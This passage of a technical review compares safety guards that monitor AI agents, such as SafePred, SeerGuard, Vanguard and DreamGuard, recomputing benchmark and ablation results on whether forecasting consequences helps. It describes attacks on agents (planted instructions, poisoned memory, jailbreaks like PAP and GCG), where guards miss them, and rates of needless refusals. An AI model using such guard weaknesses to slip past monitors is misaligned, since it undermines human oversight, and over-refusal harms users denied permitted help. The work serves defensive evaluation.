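| Guard | Long-term tasks: complied (of 44) | Long-term tasks: completed (of 44) | Short-term tasks: complied (of 56) | Short-term tasks: completed (of 56) |
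|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 10 | 46 | 12 |
| General safety prompt | 44 | 1 | 51 | 15 |
| Policies shown to the agent | 41 | 8 | 51 | 9 |
| HarmonyGuard | 41 | 3 | 52 | 21 |
| SafePred | 44 | 11 | 55 | 24 |

The correction changes what we can conclude about foresight from the experiment. SafePred's agent completed 12 more short-term tasks than the unguarded agent, but only one more of the tasks chosen for their delayed risks.

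The comparison with HarmonyGuard looks better for SafePred, with 11 long-term successes against 3. Most of that difference arises because HarmonyGuard finished seven fewer tasks than an agent with no guard. SafePred's developers argue that a guard which judges only the current state gives poor advice on long tasks. That seems plausible, but HarmonyGuard also reads little of the agent's history, which could hurt it as much as its lack of a forecast. One result in the HarmonyGuard paper counts against the limited history as the explanation. On another web benchmark, Chen and colleagues let the guard read the agent's full trajectory instead of two steps, and the share of tasks completed within policy fell from 6.0% to 4.2%. The guard had started attributing earlier violations to the current step.

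Compliance on the long-term tasks is weak evidence either way, because the unguarded agent already complied in 41 of 44, leaving only three to improve. The general safety prompt also achieved full compliance, but the agent using it completed just one task. SafePred acknowledges that current benchmarks focus on immediate violations and contain few delayed or cumulative harms.

### Removing one forecast at a time

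SafePred also reports an ablation on the long-term tasks, removing one component at a time. Its row for the complete system repeats the results for all 100 tasks, but the other rows fit a set of 44 tasks, so the table below uses the recomputed figures for the complete system.

| Version of SafePred | Complied (of 44) | Completed (of 44) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 44 | 11 |
| Without short-term prediction | 42 | 8 |
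| Without long-term prediction | 41 | 10 |
| Without guidance about the risk | 44 | 7 |
| Without guidance for the plan | 41 | 9 |

Removing the long-term prediction appears to lower success by more than 12 percentage points when compared with the published 35.0%, but by only one task when compared with the recomputed 25.0%. Compared with the recomputed figure, removing the short-term prediction reduces success by three tasks, and removing the risk guidance reduces it by four. The developers conclude from charts covering both kinds of task that long-term prediction contributes more than short-term prediction. On these 44 tasks, long-term prediction contributes more to compliance, by one task, but less to success.

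Differences this small could easily be due to chance, since an agent may succeed on only one of two attempts at the same task. The ablation also never removes both predictions together. Without the long-term statement, the guard still predicts the next screen before judging the action, and without the screen forecast, it still predicts long-term effects. Every version therefore simulates consequences, so the ablation doesn't show how SafePred would perform as a direct classifier.

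### SeerGuard's detection results

SeerGuard, which Yu and colleagues released in July 2026, protects agents that operate a phone. It uses one trained model in two stages. The first stage checks only the user's instruction and rejects openly harmful requests, such as forwarding all verification codes to another number. Ambiguous requests go through, because their danger may depend on what the screen shows. For example, "Share the first image in the album" is harmless unless that image is private. The second stage checks each proposed action, and the model writes its forecast and its reason before the label.

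The training set has 148,000 examples. About 59,000 are general safety texts, 33,000 combine phone screenshots with predicted outcomes and safety labels, and 8,000 describe phone actions in text alone. The remaining 48,000 are yes-or-no questions about what the next screen will contain. Yu and colleagues started from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads images and text.

The detection test used MobileRisk, a set of 102 unsafe and 102 safe phone trajectories. The table gives the published F1 scores, along with counts calculated from the published precision and recall.

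| Model | Unsafe trajectories flagged (of 102) | Safe trajectories flagged (of 102) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileWorld, trained only to predict screens | 52 | 21 | 0.594 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60 | 24 | 0.645 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, the untrained base model | 65 | 28 | 0.667 |
| OS-Sentinel, the base model plus fixed rules | 83 | 54 | 0.695 |
| SeerGuard's model | 81 | 41 | 0.723 |

SeerGuard's model has the highest F1, but it also flags more trajectories, both safe and unsafe, than its base model. It catches 16 more unsafe trajectories but raises 13 more false alarms, which increases its false alarm rate from 27% to about 40%. Overall accuracy rises only from 68.1% to 69.6%, or three trajectories out of 204. A high F1 is easier to get here because half the test cases are unsafe. A guard that flagged every trajectory would score 0.667, the same as the base model.

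SeerGuard's model was somewhat better than its base model and GPT-5.1 at identifying the step at which a trajectory first became unsafe, though all three scored low. Yu and colleagues gave full marks for the exact step and took off a fifth for each step of error. SeerGuard's model scored 0.361, the base model 0.312 and GPT-5.1 0.341. The benchmark defines the detection task over the full recorded trajectory, so later screens can reveal what an earlier action did. This is a less demanding test of foresight than judging an action before it runs.

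MobileWorld is the most useful comparison for assessing forecasting. It was fine-tuned from the same base model as SeerGuard to predict phone screens, but without SeerGuard's safety data, and it detected danger less well than the base model did. Learning what an action will do evidently doesn't teach a model which outcomes are bad. The safety examples must account for much of SeerGuard's improvement, alone or together with the prediction task.

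Telling those possibilities apart would require a model trained on the same safety examples with no prediction task, which Yu and colleagues did not include. All six training mixtures they tried keep the 48,000 questions about the next screen. The ideal control would drop those questions and delete the predicted outcomes from the safety examples, leaving only the labels and reasons. If it matched SeerGuard's F1 of 0.723, the predictions would have added nothing to detection.

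The size of the lead is uncertain too. In the comparison of training mixtures, the same SeerGuard configuration has an F1 of 0.711. Its accuracy is 67.6%, slightly below the base model's 68.1%. A version trained without the 8,000 text descriptions of phone actions also has an F1 of 0.711.

### SeerGuard with live phone agents

SeerGuard's effect on live agents is much clearer. Yu and colleagues tested it on MobileSafetyBench, which has 150 high-risk tasks that an agent should refuse and 100 low-risk tasks that it should complete. They combine the rates of two errors, completing a high-risk task and refusing a low-risk one, into a weighted sum, and report it at several weights. These sums imply that an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B completed about 43% of the high-risk tasks without a guard and 13% with SeerGuard, while its refusals of low-risk tasks rose from zero to 17%.

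Nearly all the protection came from checking actions. The agent completed 38% of the high-risk tasks with only the instruction screen and 13% with only the action check. This fits the benchmark, in which Yu and colleagues found openly harmful instructions in only 14 of the 150 high-risk tasks.

Using the base model as the guard, without the extra training, reduced high-risk completions to 14%, almost as low as SeerGuard's own model did. But it refused 29% of the low-risk tasks, so the extra training seems to have reduced needless refusals more than it prevented harm. Both versions use a framework that predicts consequences, so this comparison also lacks a direct classifier.

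Chance may also account for some of these differences. The agent completed 34% of the low-risk tasks under the full system and 22% with the action check alone. The full system adds only an instruction screen, which can refuse a task but can't help the agent finish one, so it shouldn't raise the completion rate. The 12-task gap suggests that results vary a good deal from run to run.

### A re-test of SafePred by the makers of a rival

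Lin and colleagues compared their own guard, DreamGuard, with SafePred on four benchmarks. DreamGuard predicts a numerical state instead of writing a forecast. SafetyDrift contains trajectories where risk builds over several steps. The other three, AgentDojo, ASB and ASSE-Security, mostly contain immediate dangers such as planted instructions, leaked data and stolen credentials. The table gives F1 as a percentage, with the false alarm rate in brackets.

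| Guard | SafetyDrift | AgentDojo | ASB | ASSE-Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 37.3 (77.8) | 78.3 (6.3) | 28.0 (0.0) | 59.4 (1.2) |
| PolicyGuard | 26.4 (66.7) | 47.3 (24.7) | 70.4 (1.9) | 79.1 (32.5) |
| GuardAgent | 74.0 (66.7) | 63.8 (30.6) | 62.6 (3.5) | 53.8 (22.2) |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | 54.8 (59.3) | 80.0 (19.6) | 40.4 (1.9) | 53.6 (0.9) |
| SafePred | 45.3 (44.4) | 48.8 (5.1) | 54.5 (1.2) | 20.5 (30.8) |
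| DreamGuard | 96.4 (3.7) | 74.9 (29.4) | 82.1 (13.6) | 82.9 (9.8) |

The first four guards make no explicit forecast. Llama Guard 4 is a general content filter, and Lin and colleagues class the other three as reactive. SafePred has a lower F1 than these guards in 11 of the 16 pairings, including all four on ASSE-Security. GuardAgent scores higher than SafePred on every benchmark here, although SafePred was much better at labelling WASP steps. SafePred raises few false alarms on AgentDojo and ASB, but only by missing about two-thirds of the unsafe trajectories.

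SafePred flagged 37.0% of the unsafe trajectories in SafetyDrift and 44.4% of the safe ones, so its warnings did not help identify unsafe trajectories. This benchmark should have suited SafePred best, because the harms in it develop over several actions.

Lin and colleagues have an interest in these results because DreamGuard is their own system. They trained it on SafetyDrift trajectories separate from those in the test, which gives it an advantage on that benchmark. For the other systems, they used published prompts where available and did no special tuning. They do not name the model that wrote SafePred's forecasts, which is an important omission given how much SafePred's performance fell with a weaker predictor. SafePred's prompt is also written for windows, menus and buttons, while these benchmarks consist largely of calls to software tools. The re-test is therefore good evidence that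 SafePred does not transfer easily to a new setting, but weaker evidence about how well it works in the setting it was designed for.

Lin and colleagues found a similar result in a smaller test with a live GPT-5.1 agent, using 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases from ASSE-Security. They placed each guard at the same checkpoint before every tool call. With no guard, the agent handled 9 of the unsafe cases safely and completed 49 of the harmless ones. SafePred raised the number of safely handled cases to 20 but reduced the number of completed ones to 35. With TS-Guard, the *ToolSafe* classifier that analyses an action without having to predict its outcome, the agent handled 32 unsafe cases safely and completed 47 harmless ones. The shared checkpoint may have left out SafePred's replanning, which would help explain why SafePred reduced task completion here after greatly increasing it on WASP.

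## Experiments that remove the prediction step from a trained guard

Xiong and colleagues removed the whole forecast from Vanguard and kept the judge, which makes theirs the closest test so far of whether writing a forecast improves the verdict. SafePred's ablation, by comparison, always kept one of its two predictions.

### How JANUS trains Vanguard

JANUS is the training method that produces the guard Vanguard. It needs partial trajectories with known endings, including many that end badly, and a group of language models generates them. One model writes the user's instruction, another specifies the tools, and a third writes the criterion for unsafe behaviour. If the danger is meant to come from the environment, another model plans how to insert malicious text into the tools' output. A Qwen model without the usual refusals then plays the agent, while a simulator model generates each tool's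 reply, so no real tool runs. A reviewer model rejects trajectories that are incomplete or miss the intended risk.

Xiong and colleagues cut each accepted trajectory at its key decision points. The guard will read the part before the cut, and the part after it is the recorded future. GPT-5.5 summarises that future and labels the first part "safe", "unsafe" or "potentially unsafe". "Unsafe" means the first part already gives enough evidence that the run will lead to harm. This produces 75,180 examples, of which 34,100 are safe, 18,665 unsafe and 22,415 potentially unsafe.

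One weakness is that the "recorded future" is itself a language model's prediction of how the tools would have responded, so a forecast can match it perfectly and still be wrong about how a real graphics driver would behave.

Vanguard starts from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and uses the same weights as both forecaster and judge. As forecaster, it reads the instruction and the trajectory so far and writes three to six sentences about what the agent will most likely do next and what will result. The prompt calls for exact tool names and recipients, and forbids verdicts and loaded words such as "harmful". As judge, it reads the same context plus the forecast, writes two to four sentences of reasoning and picks a label. The judge's prompt includes a warning that the forecast may be wrong and should be checked against the context.

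For each training example the model writes eight forecasts, and then eight verdicts on each forecast. Each verdict earns

*v* = (1 − μ) × ℓ + μ × φ

where ℓ scores the label, φ scores the format of the answer, and μ is 0.1. Getting the label right therefore carries 90% of the weight. The usefulness of a forecast, *u*, is the average of the eight verdict rewards that follow from it. The forecast itself earns

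*r* = (1 − λ) × Sim(*ŝ*, *s*) + λ × *u*

where *ŝ* is the forecast, *s* is the summary of the recorded future, and λ is 0.5 in the final system. Sim measures how far each of the two texts implies the other.

Suppose a correct label scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the format is always valid. A forecast with a similarity of 0.8 that leads to six correct verdicts out of eight has a usefulness of 0.775 and receives a reward of about 0.79. A vaguer forecast with a similarity of 0.4 that leads to eight correct verdicts receives 0.70. Training compares the eight forecasts for the same example and makes the above-average ones more likely. It trains the verdicts similarly, comparing those that share a forecast.

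### Taking the forecast away

In the ablation, the guards protected a Qwen3-32B agent on three benchmarks. AgentDojo supplied 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks that used planted instructions. AgentLAB has 400 attacks that develop over many turns, half through chains of tool calls and half through poisoned memory. The 570 LPS-Bench tasks in this test cover computer-use plans whose harm may come from delayed consequences. A guard stops a run only if it gives the label "unsafe". In the table, utility is the share of AgentDojo's harmless tasks that the agent completed, and the other columns give attack success rates.

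| Guard | AgentDojo utility | AgentDojo | AgentLAB | LPS-Bench | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.680 | 0.166 | 0.288 | 0.842 | 0.432 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 0.588 | 0.066 | 0.123 | 0.323 | 0.171 |
| No forecasting in training or in use | 0.526 | 0.092 | 0.143 | 0.211 | 0.149 |
| Trained with forecasts, none in use | 0.557 | 0.078 | 0.128 | 0.163 | 0.123 |
| Vanguard | 0.680 | 0.054 | 0.088 | 0.075 | 0.072 |
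| Vanguard's judge with an oracle forecast | 0.680 | 0.041 | 0.063 | 0.053 | 0.052 |

When Vanguard ran without forecasts, mean attack success rose from 0.072 to 0.123 and the agent completed 54 harmless tasks instead of 66. The forecasts evidently did more than make Vanguard block more actions, since that would have stopped harmless tasks as well as attacks. Random variation between training runs can't explain the difference, because the same trained weights produced both results.

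Removing the prediction step had the largest effect on LPS-Bench, where successful attacks rose from 43 to 93 out of 570. They rose from 35 to 51 out of 400 on AgentLAB and from 51 to 74 out of 949 on AgentDojo. One would expect this pattern if forecasting helps mainly with delayed harms, such as an upgrade that breaks an earlier setup, and less with planted instructions that a judge can recognise immediately.

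Removing the forecasting task from training as well raised mean attack success to 0.149. Compared with that version, training with forecasts and writing them in use lowered attack success by 0.077, while training with them but writing none in use lowered it by 0.026, about a third as much. Learning to forecast therefore seems to make the model a somewhat better judge even when it no longer forecasts, but most of the gain depends on writing the forecast each time. For harmless tasks, a smaller share of the benefit remained without written forecasts, 3 of the 15 tasks that forecasting saved.

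The one-third figure is rough because Xiong and colleagues trained each version once, and the fraction depends heavily on the 0.149 result. If a second training run had given 0.135, the fraction would be about a fifth. At 0.165, it would be nearly half.

Forecasting also accounts for a minority of the total protection. Vanguard cut mean attack success by 0.360 compared with no guard, and the version that never forecast cut it by 0.283, or 79% as much, so a developer choosing what to build first should probably start with a judge.

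The oracle row shows how much a better forecast could still add. Giving the guard a summary of the real continuation lowered mean attack success to 0.052 and did not change utility. Vanguard's own forecasts achieved about 72% of the improvement that this summary gave over no forecast, which is a good result for an 8-billion-parameter model. But about 94 of the 1,919 attacks succeeded even with the oracle forecast. Better prediction would not have stopped those, so most of them presumably came from errors in judging.

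### Whether the judge becomes a fair direct classifier

Vanguard's judge had a forecast in its prompt throughout training. Withholding the forecast gives it an unfamiliar kind of input, and for that reason alone it may do worse than a judge trained without forecasts. The missing forecast might also make the judge choose "potentially unsafe" more often, a label that lets the action through. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks, which suggests that the judge wrongly labelled more actions "unsafe".

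Another flaw works in the opposite direction and could make the ablation understate what forecasting contributes. The judge must decide whether the future trajectory will contain harmful actions, and must write two to four sentences of reasoning before giving its label. A judge without a forecast could use those sentences to make a short one. To the extent that it does, the ablation compares a separate, specially trained forecast with an improvised one.

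The version trained without forecasts performs suspiciously badly, even though it avoids the problem of the unfamiliar prompt and so seems the better stand-in for a direct classifier. The untrained Qwen3-8B had lower attack success on AgentDojo (0.066 against 0.092) and AgentLAB (0.123 against 0.143), and it let the agent finish 57 harmless tasks instead of 51. Training improved results only on LPS-Bench. Tens of thousands of labelled examples should not make a classifier worse, so either the invented trajectories differ too much from AgentDojo and AgentLAB, or the training recipe suits a guard that forecasts and was not tuned for one that doesn't.

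The training recipe could help Vanguard even if the content of its forecasts were worthless. The judge learns nothing from a set of eight verdicts if they all receive the same reward, because none is above or below average. With eight different forecasts per example, the trainer has eight sets of verdicts and picks one in which the rewards differ. A judge trained without forecasts may have only one set per example, and so learn from fewer examples.

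The untrained model is arguably the fairer baseline on AgentDojo and AgentLAB, and Vanguard still outperforms it in every comparison. But these results mix the effects of training and forecasting. Two more controls would separate them. One is a direct classifier tuned as carefully as Vanguard. The other is a judge that writes three to six sentences of ordinary analysis where Vanguard writes its forecast. If that judge matched Vanguard, the benefit would come from the extra text rather than the forecast.

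Xiong and colleagues also tested how early the guards could detect danger by giving each one only the first part of a run. If Vanguard's advantage comes from foresight, it should be clearest when the guard has the least text. With the first quarter of each run, Vanguard's mean attack success over the three benchmarks was 0.280. Qwen3Guard, an ordinary safety classifier of the same size, did better, averaging 0.246 on the published figures. The difference comes entirely from LPS-Bench, where Qwen3Guard scored 0.332 and Vanguard 0.498. Qwen3Guard's result there may be a fluke, because its score worsened to 0.516 when it was given half the run. From the halfway point on, Vanguard led on attack success on all three benchmarks. Its forecasts seem to help a guard more with connecting evidence that has already appeared than with detecting danger before there is much evidence.

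### Accurate forecasts and useful forecasts

The weight λ sets how much training rewards forecasts for matching the recorded future (fidelity) versus leading the judge to the right label (usefulness). Xiong and colleagues varied it from 0, for fidelity alone, to 1, for usefulness alone. They also trained a "decoupled" version, in which forecasting and judging were separate tasks and the forecaster received no reward from the judge.

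| Training of the forecast | AgentDojo utility | Mean attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity only (λ = 0) | 0.351 | 0.145 |
| λ = 0.25 | 0.567 | 0.078 |
| Equal weights (λ = 0.5, Vanguard) | 0.680 | 0.072 |
| λ = 0.75 | 0.464 | 0.034 |
| Usefulness only (λ = 1) | 0.392 | 0.129 |
| Decoupled | 0.639 | 0.254 |

When training rewarded fidelity alone, attack success was about the same as in the version that never forecast, and the agent finished only 34 harmless tasks, compared with 51 in that version. A plausible reason is that a similarity score treats every sentence alike. If the agent is going to read four files, send a routine message and then delete a folder, a forecast that gets everything right except the deletion will score well but mislead the judge about the one event that matters.

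Training with the usefulness reward alone also did badly, which is more surprising because it directly rewards what the guard needs. The same weights produce and interpret the forecast, so training could settle on phrases that signal "call this unsafe" but have little connection to what the agent will do. The guard would then be a direct classifier with an extra step, and those signals might fail on trajectories unlike those in training. Nobody has established that this happened, but scoring the usefulness-only forecasts against the recorded futures would be a simple check.

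The decoupled version shows that a forecast can be worse than none. Its attack success rate was 0.254, well above the 0.149 of the version that never forecast, with most of the damage on LPS-Bench, where the rate was 0.484. Utility stayed fairly high at 0.639, so this guard erred mostly by letting attacks through. A judge would do this if it relied on forecasts that sounded harmless, which a forecaster will often produce when it describes the most likely next steps. The result is a bad sign for guards that add a general-purpose predictor to a judge that was not trained with it, although one training run is weak evidence.

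The setting λ = 0.75 produced the lowest attack success, 0.034, compared with 0.052 for the oracle. The oracle's result is therefore not a lower bound on attack success considered alone. The λ = 0.75 setting achieved its result partly by obstructing the agent, which completed 45 harmless tasks instead of 66.

Vanguard completed 55 harmless tasks with λ set to 0.25, 66 at 0.5 and 45 at 0.75. These results suggest that it is less robust over a moderate range of λ than Xiong and colleagues claim. Each setting had only one training run, however, so some of the variation could be chance. The sweep also used the same benchmarks as the main results. If 0.5 was chosen from the sweep, the full system had an advantage over the ablated versions, because nobody tried several settings for them and kept the best.

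### Predicting a state instead of a text

A second ablation comes from DreamGuard, which predicts a numerical state instead of writing a forecast. A frozen language model, Qwen3-4B, turns the instruction, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of 2,560 numbers. A small recurrent network uses these lists to update its running state and predict the next one. Two small predictors then take the predicted state, the action and the instruction as input.

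Lin and colleagues train the network in two stages. In the first, it learns to predict the numerical representation of the next observation, without safety labels. In the second, it learns to predict whether the current action is itself hazardous, along with a warning level. The warning level is 1 at the hazardous step and the step before it, 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before, and 0 earlier than that. Through the warning level, a guard that predicts one step ahead can learn about harm several steps away. A calibration step then sets the alarm thresholds from the scores of safe trajectories.

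The ablation that removes the prediction step keeps the running state but scores the present state instead of the predicted one. The table also shows three other versions, all tested on ASSE-Security. An intervention counts as early if it comes strictly before the first hazardous step.

| Version of DreamGuard | F1 | Risk recall | False alarm rate | Unsafe runs with early intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
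| Complete | 82.9% | 77.2% | 9.8% | 34.8% |
| Scores the present state, not the predicted one | 76.3% | 76.1% | 25.4% | 43.2% |
| No running state, only the current step | 74.7% | 100.0% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| No first training stage | 70.3% | 100.0% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| No second training stage | 77.1% | 64.1% | 2.4% | 9.8% |

Scoring the predicted state barely changed how many unsafe trajectories the guard caught, but it reduced false alarms. Without it, the false alarm rate was two and a half times as high, a difference of 15.6 percentage points. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. When Lin and colleagues repeated their main evaluation with different random seeds, the false alarm rate on SafetyDrift had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, although they did not repeat the ablations in this way.

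Removing the prediction raises early interventions from 34.8% to 43.2%, but this probably isn't evidence in favour of removing it, because a guard that raises more alarms at random will also raise more of them before the hazard arrives. The version without the first training stage has the highest early-intervention figure in the table, but it also flags 92% of safe trajectories. Its F1 of 70.3% is barely above the 68% or so that a guard would get here by flagging everything.

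That version also suggests that learning to predict matters more than using the prediction. Skipping the first stage ruined the guard, while leaving out the predicted state when the guard was running only made it noticeably worse. In Vanguard, by contrast, most of the gain depended on using the forecast at run time. The two systems can't be compared directly, because DreamGuard's network has no prior knowledge of how trajectories unfold and must get it from the first stage, whereas Vanguard began as a language model that had already been trained on a great deal of text about software.

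DreamGuard's ablation has a clear advantage over Vanguard's because it doesn't involve removing part of a written prompt, and every version is calibrated the same way. However, Lin and colleagues ran it on ASSE-Security, where most dangers are immediate, and kept the thresholds from SafetyDrift unchanged. Some of the extra false alarms may therefore occur only because the present-state score transfers less well to new data. An ablation on SafetyDrift would be a better test of foresight.

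It is also possible that the predicted state helps because the action goes through one more layer of learned processing, not because the state resembles the future. People can't read the state, so they can't tell which explanation is right by inspecting it.

### Learning from consequences and then scoring directly

Pandya and colleagues introduced ReGuard, a control-theoretic guardrail, in October 2025. It learns from simulated outcomes and returns a single score, so it counts as a direct classifier, but one that accounts for long-term consequences.

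The method starts from a failure margin, ℓ(*s*), which measures how far a situation *s* is from failure. For a car it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and for a shopping agent it is the budget minus the total in the cart. A negative margin means failure. The value of the agent's current position, *z*, is the smallest margin it will meet from now on if it does its best to stay safe:

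*V*(*z*) = max over strategies of [ min over time of ℓ(*s*) ]

An action is then worth the smaller of two numbers, the margin right after it and the value of the position it leads to. If that is negative, failure has become unavoidable, and the guard substitutes a safer action. Training uses a slightly modified version:

*Q*(*z*, *a*) = (1 − γ) × ℓ(*s*′) + γ × min{ ℓ(*s*′), max *Q*(*z*′, *a*′) }

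Here *s*′ and *z*′ are the situation and position after action *a*, the inner maximum is taken over the next action *a*′, and γ is 0.99. Each update moves information about failure back by one step, so after enough training the score of an early action reflects a collision much later.

One of the shopping tests shows why the horizon matters. A cart holds seven items worth $469.89, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove five items before checkout. If it first removes the two cheapest, at $14.47 and $16.99, a check on only the next step would not flag either removal, because each lowers the total. But the two cheapest items left cost $23.95 and $34.00, so three more removals can't bring the total below $57.95. The second removal made failure certain three steps before it happened. A score trained on complete runs can be negative at that point without any text about the checkout.

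To test whether training on longer-term outcomes helps, Pandya and colleagues trained a second monitor from the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model as ReGuard, using 200,000 driving examples labelled by whether the very next state was a crash. They paired it with the driver trained on labels from the controller that knew the car's true position. That driver had an 81.9% success rate on its own. The pair did not substantially improve on the unguarded agents, because the monitor warned too late for the car to steer away. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three agents tested. Both monitors score risk directly, so how far ahead the training signal looks appears to be the main difference, but ReGuard also trained for 66 hours, compared with the monitor's two, and learned its recovery manoeuvres together with its warnings.

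General-purpose models without special training judged the driving scene very poorly. Converted to this report's terms, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had a risk recall of 92% but also rejected about 98% of the safe actions, while Llama-3.1-70B caught only 5% of the dangerous ones. On the shopping task, however, GPT-4o kept seven of eight carts within budget with no training on the task, the same number as ReGuard, and three smaller Llama models each managed four or five. Training on outcomes appears to help where a model's existing knowledge is weak, as with angles and distances in text, and to add little where the model can already work out the answer, but eight carts are too few to support a stronger conclusion.

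No version of ReGuard wrote a forecast first, so the experiments do not show whether the same small model would have done even better that way. ReGuard almost never rejected a safe driving action, but it recognised only 56% of the unsafe ones, meaning those from which its own recovery driver then failed to escape. Pandya and colleagues attribute the missed cases to the score overestimating how well the recovery driver can cope. Because the score is just a number, a developer cannot tell from it which escape route was assumed.

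## Prompt experiments that ask about consequences or about safety

Most comparisons between forecasting and direct judgement are hard to interpret because a guard trained to forecast has usually also been trained on different data. A prompt experiment avoids this problem by using the same model and changing only the instruction. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (Wu, Quan and colleagues, 2025) compared an instruction to think about safety with an instruction to think about consequences. The models tested answered chat requests and took no actions, so the results apply only indirectly to guards for agents.

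### Three instructions for the same model

Wu and colleagues wanted to test for consequence-blindness, their term for reacting to how a request sounds and neglecting what answering it would lead to. They distinguish semantic risk (alarming wording) from outcome risk (real harm if the model complies). When the two differ, a consequence-blind model either answers a dangerous request that is innocently worded or refuses a harmless one such as "How to kill a Python process?"

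In the base configuration, the model received only the request. The safety configuration added an instruction to evaluate the request's "safety and appropriateness" before responding. The consequence configuration added an instruction to think first about what would happen in the real world if the model complied, including any harm.

Wu and colleagues tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They sent the models harmful requests from the StrongReject benchmark, first unaltered and then with three jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to answer what it should refuse. PAP rewrites the request persuasively, GCG adds a meaningless string found by an optimizer, and the prefix attack puts special tokens in front. They also sent harmless requests containing alarming words, taken from XSTest. They sampled ten responses per request, and a fine-tuned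 language model judged whether each response fulfilled the request. The table shows the percentage of requests fulfilled, which should be low in every column except the last.

| Model | Instruction | No attack | PAP | GCG | Prefix | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Base | 35.3 | 72.8 | 76.0 | 84.2 | 65.6 |
| Qwen | Safety | 7.7 | 35.0 | 58.2 | 53.6 | 45.7 |
| Qwen | Consequence | 6.3 | 27.0 | 61.2 | 55.8 | 50.0 |
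| Mistral | Base | 77.3 | 87.8 | 97.2 | 98.5 | 78.6 |
| Mistral | Safety | 22.8 | 59.2 | 93.3 | 94.5 | 59.8 |
| Mistral | Consequence | 24.5 | 48.1 | 89.7 | 94.5 | 64.2 |

The paper reports that the consequence wording improved Qwen's defence against PAP by 22.9% over the safety wording. This is a relative change, from 35.0% to 27.0%, or 8 percentage points. The reported gain of about 10% on harmless requests is also relative, as Qwen answered 45.7% of them with the safety wording and 50.0% with the consequence wording. It answered 65.6% with no added instruction, so both wordings caused needless refusals, though the consequence wording caused fewer.

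The consequence wording's advantage came mostly from the persuasion attack, PAP. Averaged over the three jailbreaks, Qwen fulfilled 48.9% of requests with the safety wording and 48.0% with the consequence wording, while Mistral fulfilled 82.3% and 77.4%. PAP changes how a request sounds but not what an answer would enable, so it makes sense that asking about consequences helps there. GCG and the prefix attack disrupt the model's processing more directly and may prevent it from analyzing consequences.

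Mistral's results on harmless requests are somewhat uncertain. Without an added instruction, it answered 78.6% of them in this experiment but 70.7% in a later one in the same paper. This unexplained 7.9-point difference is larger than the 4.4 points that the consequence wording gained over the safety wording.

The consequence instruction also has the model describe what could go wrong rather than give a neutral forecast, so it may simply make the model more cautious. The experiment does not control how much the model writes either, so a longer analysis could account for some of the difference.

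### A benchmark and training data for consequence-blindness

To measure the problem more directly, Wu and colleagues built CB-Bench, a set of 600 requests in 150 groups of four. Each request combines a background sentence with a question. In one example, a burglar and a trainee locksmith both ask how to pick a lock, and a criminology student and someone who has been picking neighbours' locks both ask about the law on lockpicking tools. A model fails if it refuses the burglar but helps the locksmith, or if it answers the student but refuses the person who has been picking neighbours' locks.

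This scoring is debatable because the likely consequences depend on who is asking. Harm is more likely when the person has announced a burglary, so a model could think carefully about consequences and still treat the burglar and the locksmith differently.

All twelve models in the main test made both errors. They answered 17% to 84% of the disguised dangerous requests, and their rate of needless refusals ranged from 5% to 65%. Models that made fewer errors of one kind tended to make more of the other.

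Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen and Mistral on 4,000 examples with written reasoning about consequences. For comparison, they trained other copies on general safety reasoning about requests from the same pool, and on those answers with the reasoning removed. The table shows percentage error rates on CB-Bench.

| Training examples | Qwen: dangerous requests answered | Qwen: harmless requests refused | Mistral: dangerous requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests refused |
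|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6 | 26.0 | 70.1 | 17.3 |
| Answers without reasoning | 14.8 | 68.8 | 8.7 | 74.2 |
| General safety reasoning | 19.5 | 55.0 | 24.6 | 52.9 |
| Consequence reasoning | 16.7 | 53.2 | 20.0 | 51.3 |

Adding general safety reasoning cut needless refusals by 14 points for Qwen and 21 for Mistral, but both models then answered more dangerous requests. Replacing it with reasoning about consequences lowered both error rates by 2 to 5 points. Adding reasoning therefore made a larger difference than focusing it on consequences.

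Even that small advantage may not come from forecasting. The instructions for writing the consequence examples included a policy of refusing only when harm would be clear, direct and unavoidable, and a model could learn this policy without learning to forecast. The advantage could also come from the model that wrote the examples, which, according to the paper, was much larger for the consequence examples than for the general ones.

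Wu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations. In the middle layers, it could distinguish dangerous outcomes from harmless ones almost perfectly, even when the wording suggested the opposite, but its accuracy fell in later layers. This suggests that the models often encoded the relevant information but failed to use it. A forecast is most likely to help in such cases.

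### Newer models and tool calls

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of wordings on newer models. In the closest later test, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) switched written reasoning on and off in four open reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They sampled 32 responses per request in each mode and took the majority outcome. This outcome was the same in both modes for between 70% and 97% of requests, and no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests.

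Ri and colleagues also inserted safety reminders into the reasoning. A short safety text at the start reduced Olmo-3-7B-Think's compliance with harmful requests from 70.6% to 30.7%, but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 21.2% to 49.1%. The reminders were about safety in general, so an instruction to consider consequences might do better. Still, the result suggests that any such instruction may work partly by making the model more cautious.

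Results from chat may not carry over to tool calls. Mou and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard-8B, a guard model built for conversations, on individual steps of agent trajectories. It caught 85% of unsafe steps in a set where users made harmful requests, but under 2% in a set where attackers had planted instructions in otherwise ordinary tasks.

### Whether reasoning helps without a forecast

If ordinary reasoning improves safety verdicts, a guard that forecasts consequences could benefit just from writing more, whatever the forecast contains. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) first argued in *GuardReasoner* that reasoning does improve verdicts. They trained guards on about 127,000 examples with step-by-step reasoning that GPT-4o had written after being given the correct labels. Reasoning raised the average F1 of a 1-billion-parameter guard from 74.7 to 81.0 and of an 8-billion-parameter guard from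 67.5 to 83.3.

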